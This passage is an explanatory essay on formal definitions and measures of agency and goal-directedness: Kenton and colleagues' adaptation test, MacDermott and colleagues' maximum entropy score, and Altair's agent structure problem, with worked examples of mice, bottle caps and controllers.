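- If the mouse gets cheese at the same rate wherever it stands, it stops responding to changes in the ice. It cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
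- If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it stops responding to changes in the cheese as well. It was adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

An algorithm uses results like these to label the mouse's movement as a decision and the cheese as its goal. The mouse has to be able to learn about each change. If the experimenter altered the ice for one trial without warning, the mouse would go right as usual, and this would not be evidence against its being an agent.

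The cap by itself fails the adaptation test, because if a bottler switches to necks 2 millimetres wider, the old caps stay the same size and leak. This test gives a better reason to exclude the cap than the compression test does, because we don't have to invent any outputs for the cap.

But suppose we include the designer in the model. She can order caps of 28 or 30 millimetres, and the water stays in only if the cap matches the neck. She orders 28-millimetre caps for 28-millimetre necks. If someone changes the necks to 30 millimetres and tells her, she orders 30-millimetre caps. If the factory had only one mould, her order would make no difference to the caps, and she would have no reason to respond to the necks. Her choice passes the same tests as the mouse's, so the cap together with its designer is an agent whose goal is to keep the water in.

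A model might leave out the designer even though the experimenter waits long enough for her to redesign the cap. Kenton and colleagues point out that when a model omits a decision, their algorithm instead labels the variables that decision directly affects as decisions. It would therefore label the cap's width a decision, although nobody in the model makes it.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the thermostat. If its heater started to cool the room, an installed thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its creation process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This account also makes the difference between optimized and optimizing things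 partly a matter of timing. Only changes made before the bottle cap's design is finished affect its shape, whereas a person by the shelf can adapt at any time.

The definition gives the expected answers for most of Filan's other examples. He would play Go differently if someone told him that the player with less territory wins, so he is an agent no matter who is standing behind him. His liver would not change its behavior if its work started to reduce his income, so it isn't pursuing money. However, it presumably also wouldn't change its response if releasing sugar started to lower blood sugar, so it wouldn't be an agent for blood sugar either, unless the model includes evolution. Filan was sure that the liver optimizes something, so the definition is probably narrower than his concept of an optimizer.

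The engineer has a more serious complaint about the definition from Kenton and colleagues. They say that a controller together with its training process is an agent, but that the trained controller alone generally isn't, because nothing in it changes after training. Barnett's lunar lander would therefore not be an agent as it steers into the crater. A fixed program can still adapt if it receives information about a change as input. A car's route planner, for example, chooses another road when its map shows a closed bridge, without anyone rewriting the program. The engineer worries mostly about controllers like the route planner, but the lander is dangerous too.

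Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly identifies decisions and goals, assuming the system consists of agents that always respond in the best way to any change. The proof therefore doesn't justify the definition to someone who doubts that a given system contains an agent. It also requires the modeller to separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from *mechanism variables*, such as how slippery the ice is.

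### Degrees of goal-directedness

That requirement was one reason for a rival definition. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, complain that the earlier paper doesn't define a mechanism variable. The same mouse contains an agent if the modeller draws these variables and no agent if she leaves them out. (Matt MacDermott had also worked on *Discovering Agents* and on the utility-based measures of 2023.) They return to Dennett's idea that goals are worth attributing when they help to predict behaviour, and measure how much they help:

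score = the maximum over π of the average of [log π(action) − log(1/*n*)].

Here *n* is the number of available actions, and π(action) is the probability that a model agent gives to the action the system takes. The model agents all have the same goal but differ in competence. For each attainable average utility, the model agent is the most random policy that reaches it, so using it adds no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and competence. Over a series of decisions, the score is the sum of the terms. MacDermott and colleagues call the score *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

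Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model agent does the same, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gets ln ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2 (about 0.69, or 1 bit), the maximum for two options.

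If the cheese is equally often on either side, a mouse that always turns right finds it half of the time. It does no better than a mouse that tosses a coin, so it scores 0. If the cheese is always on the right, the same mouse scores 0.69. A system whose action never varies can get any score from zero to the maximum, depending on how often a different action would be better. MacDermott and colleagues prove that such a system gets the maximum, the logarithm of the number of options, if its action is the only best one, and that it scores 0 if it can't affect the goal at all.

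For the cap, everything then depends on which options we list.

| Options for the cap | Score for keeping the water in |
|---|---|
| It can only sit on the neck | 0 bits |
| It can be on the neck or missing | 1 bit |
| It can have any of 1,000 shapes, 4 of which seal the bottle | About 8 bits |
| It can cover the neck or a hole, and half of the bottles have a hole | 0 bits |
| The same, but only one bottle in ten has a hole | About 0.5 bits |

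The 8 bits in the third row are log₂(1,000 ÷ 4), which is the score that Yudkowsky's measure gives if the alternative is a random shape. The original false positive is therefore back, although an engineer who included drilled bottles among the circumstances could mostly get rid of it. (The last two rows assume that covering the wrong opening always costs the same amount of water.)

Multiplying the utilities by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore counts as just as goal-directed towards the cheese as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this can be fixed by making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

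When the goal is unknown, the measure is the highest score over a class of possible goals. If the class includes goals about the system's own actions, any system that acts predictably, like Dovetail's stone, gets the maximum. Choosing goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up, avoids this.

Under one of their theorems, a system that affects one thing only through another is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer thing as towards the further one. A liver that affects income only through health therefore scores at least as high for health as for income. Its score for the composition of the blood is at least as high as its score for health, so the regress that a reader of Filan's post noticed in 2018 applies here too.

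*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that this definition has conceptual and technical problems, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott and colleagues had already accepted part of this. They describe the score as the evidence a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean that someone measured the wrong ones. The 2025 paper holds that looking for goals inside a system is also problematic, because it is unclear which internal states should count as goals.

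### Whether behaviour implies structure

Systems that behave alike can also work very differently inside, as *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out, and a good poker player can lose through bad luck. But if behaviour in enough different circumstances determined a system's internal structure, Filan's question and the behavioural tests would have the same answer. Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on the question. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture".

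Altair tried to make the agent structure problem precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), after leading a small team working on it at AI Safety Camp. By agent-like behaviour he means steering the world to a specific outcome in a wide range of environments. By agent-like structure he means three parts: a model of the world that improves with observation, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values used to choose among those results.

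He imagines running every possible policy for a certain time in each of a large class of environments, and discarding the policies that perform badly. The class has to be varied. If it contained only mazes without loops, the policy of keeping the left hand on the wall would always get out, though nobody would call it an agent. Similarly, the bottle cap would pass the filter without any agent-like structure if the class contained only upright, undamaged bottles, but environments with drills, flames and drinking straws would eliminate it.

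A giant look-up table could pass any such filter, because it can list the right action for every sequence of observations. Altair therefore also limits the length of a policy's description. With two possible observations per step, a table needs over a million rows for step 20 alone and over a trillion for step 40, while a program that computes its actions can stay short. No ten-line program does well everywhere, so he never sets the limit below the length of a true agent. The limit doesn't exclude the bottle cap either, because "stay put" is about as short as a policy can be.

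He hopes for a theorem on how much agent structure a policy must have, given its length, its running time and how close its performance comes to the ideal. But he writes that he doesn't have even a conjecture, because he hasn't defined performance or structure. He would be just as excited by a proof that some policy does well everywhere without any agent structure.

Commenters on Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) have looked for such cases. One suggested a nuclear bomb, which reliably scatters distant objects, and a pathogen that makes a whole population cough without planning anything. The commenter didn't think these settled the matter, because scattered objects aren't a narrow target and someone might reply that the pathogen's builder did the planning.

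Later results mainly concern the world model, the first of Altair's three parts. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's 2024 theorem that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that if an agent can achieve, in a suitable sense, every goal that requires up to *n* steps of planning, then an approximate model of its environment can be computed from the agent, with an error of order 1/√*n*. Quadrupling *n* therefore halves the bound on the error. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), Dovetail's researchers extended the result to environments that are random and only partly visible, and showed that goals made of two subgoals are enough.

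The 2025 paper contrasts its theorem with the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. The paper argues that the older theorem shows only that a controller that minimizes the entropy of its surroundings must act deterministically, and that this isn't meaningful evidence of a model. The bottle cap supports this point because it always does the same thing but models nothing.

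Still, "contains" in the newer theorem means less than Altair wants. The method infers the model from the agent's choices, so it would work equally well on a huge look-up table that made the same choices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to what Altair wants by proving that a system which does nearly as well as possible, on average, at certain families of prediction tasks must have internal states, including memory, that differ between the situations those tasks distinguish. The required structure therefore depends on the tasks.

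### Checking a system before it runs

The engineer can sometimes apply the adaptation test by reading the design. If her controller's weights stay fixed and none of its inputs could carry information about a change, it can't adapt. Showing that a controller can adapt is harder, because she would have to work out how it responds to that information.

She can calculate the compression formula and the goal-directedness score on paper for something as simple as a cap. For a neural network, she would need to record what it does. MacDermott and colleagues add that their score also requires running various policies in the environment.

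Altair's theorem, if someone proved it, would give a minimum amount of agent structure based on the size of the controller, how long it ran and how well it did. These facts are already available after training, so no one would have to examine the network's internals, and the result would come before the robot's release. Filan had hoped to work in the other direction, from the code to a verdict. According to *Defining agents*, another page of Dovetail's wiki, this would probably require finding where a system represents its world model and its values, and the page lists a formal criterion as an open research problem. MacDermott and colleagues plan to try something in between, by computing their score for goals defined on a network's hidden states. This would show whether the network's behaviour fits such a goal, but they would still have to run the network.
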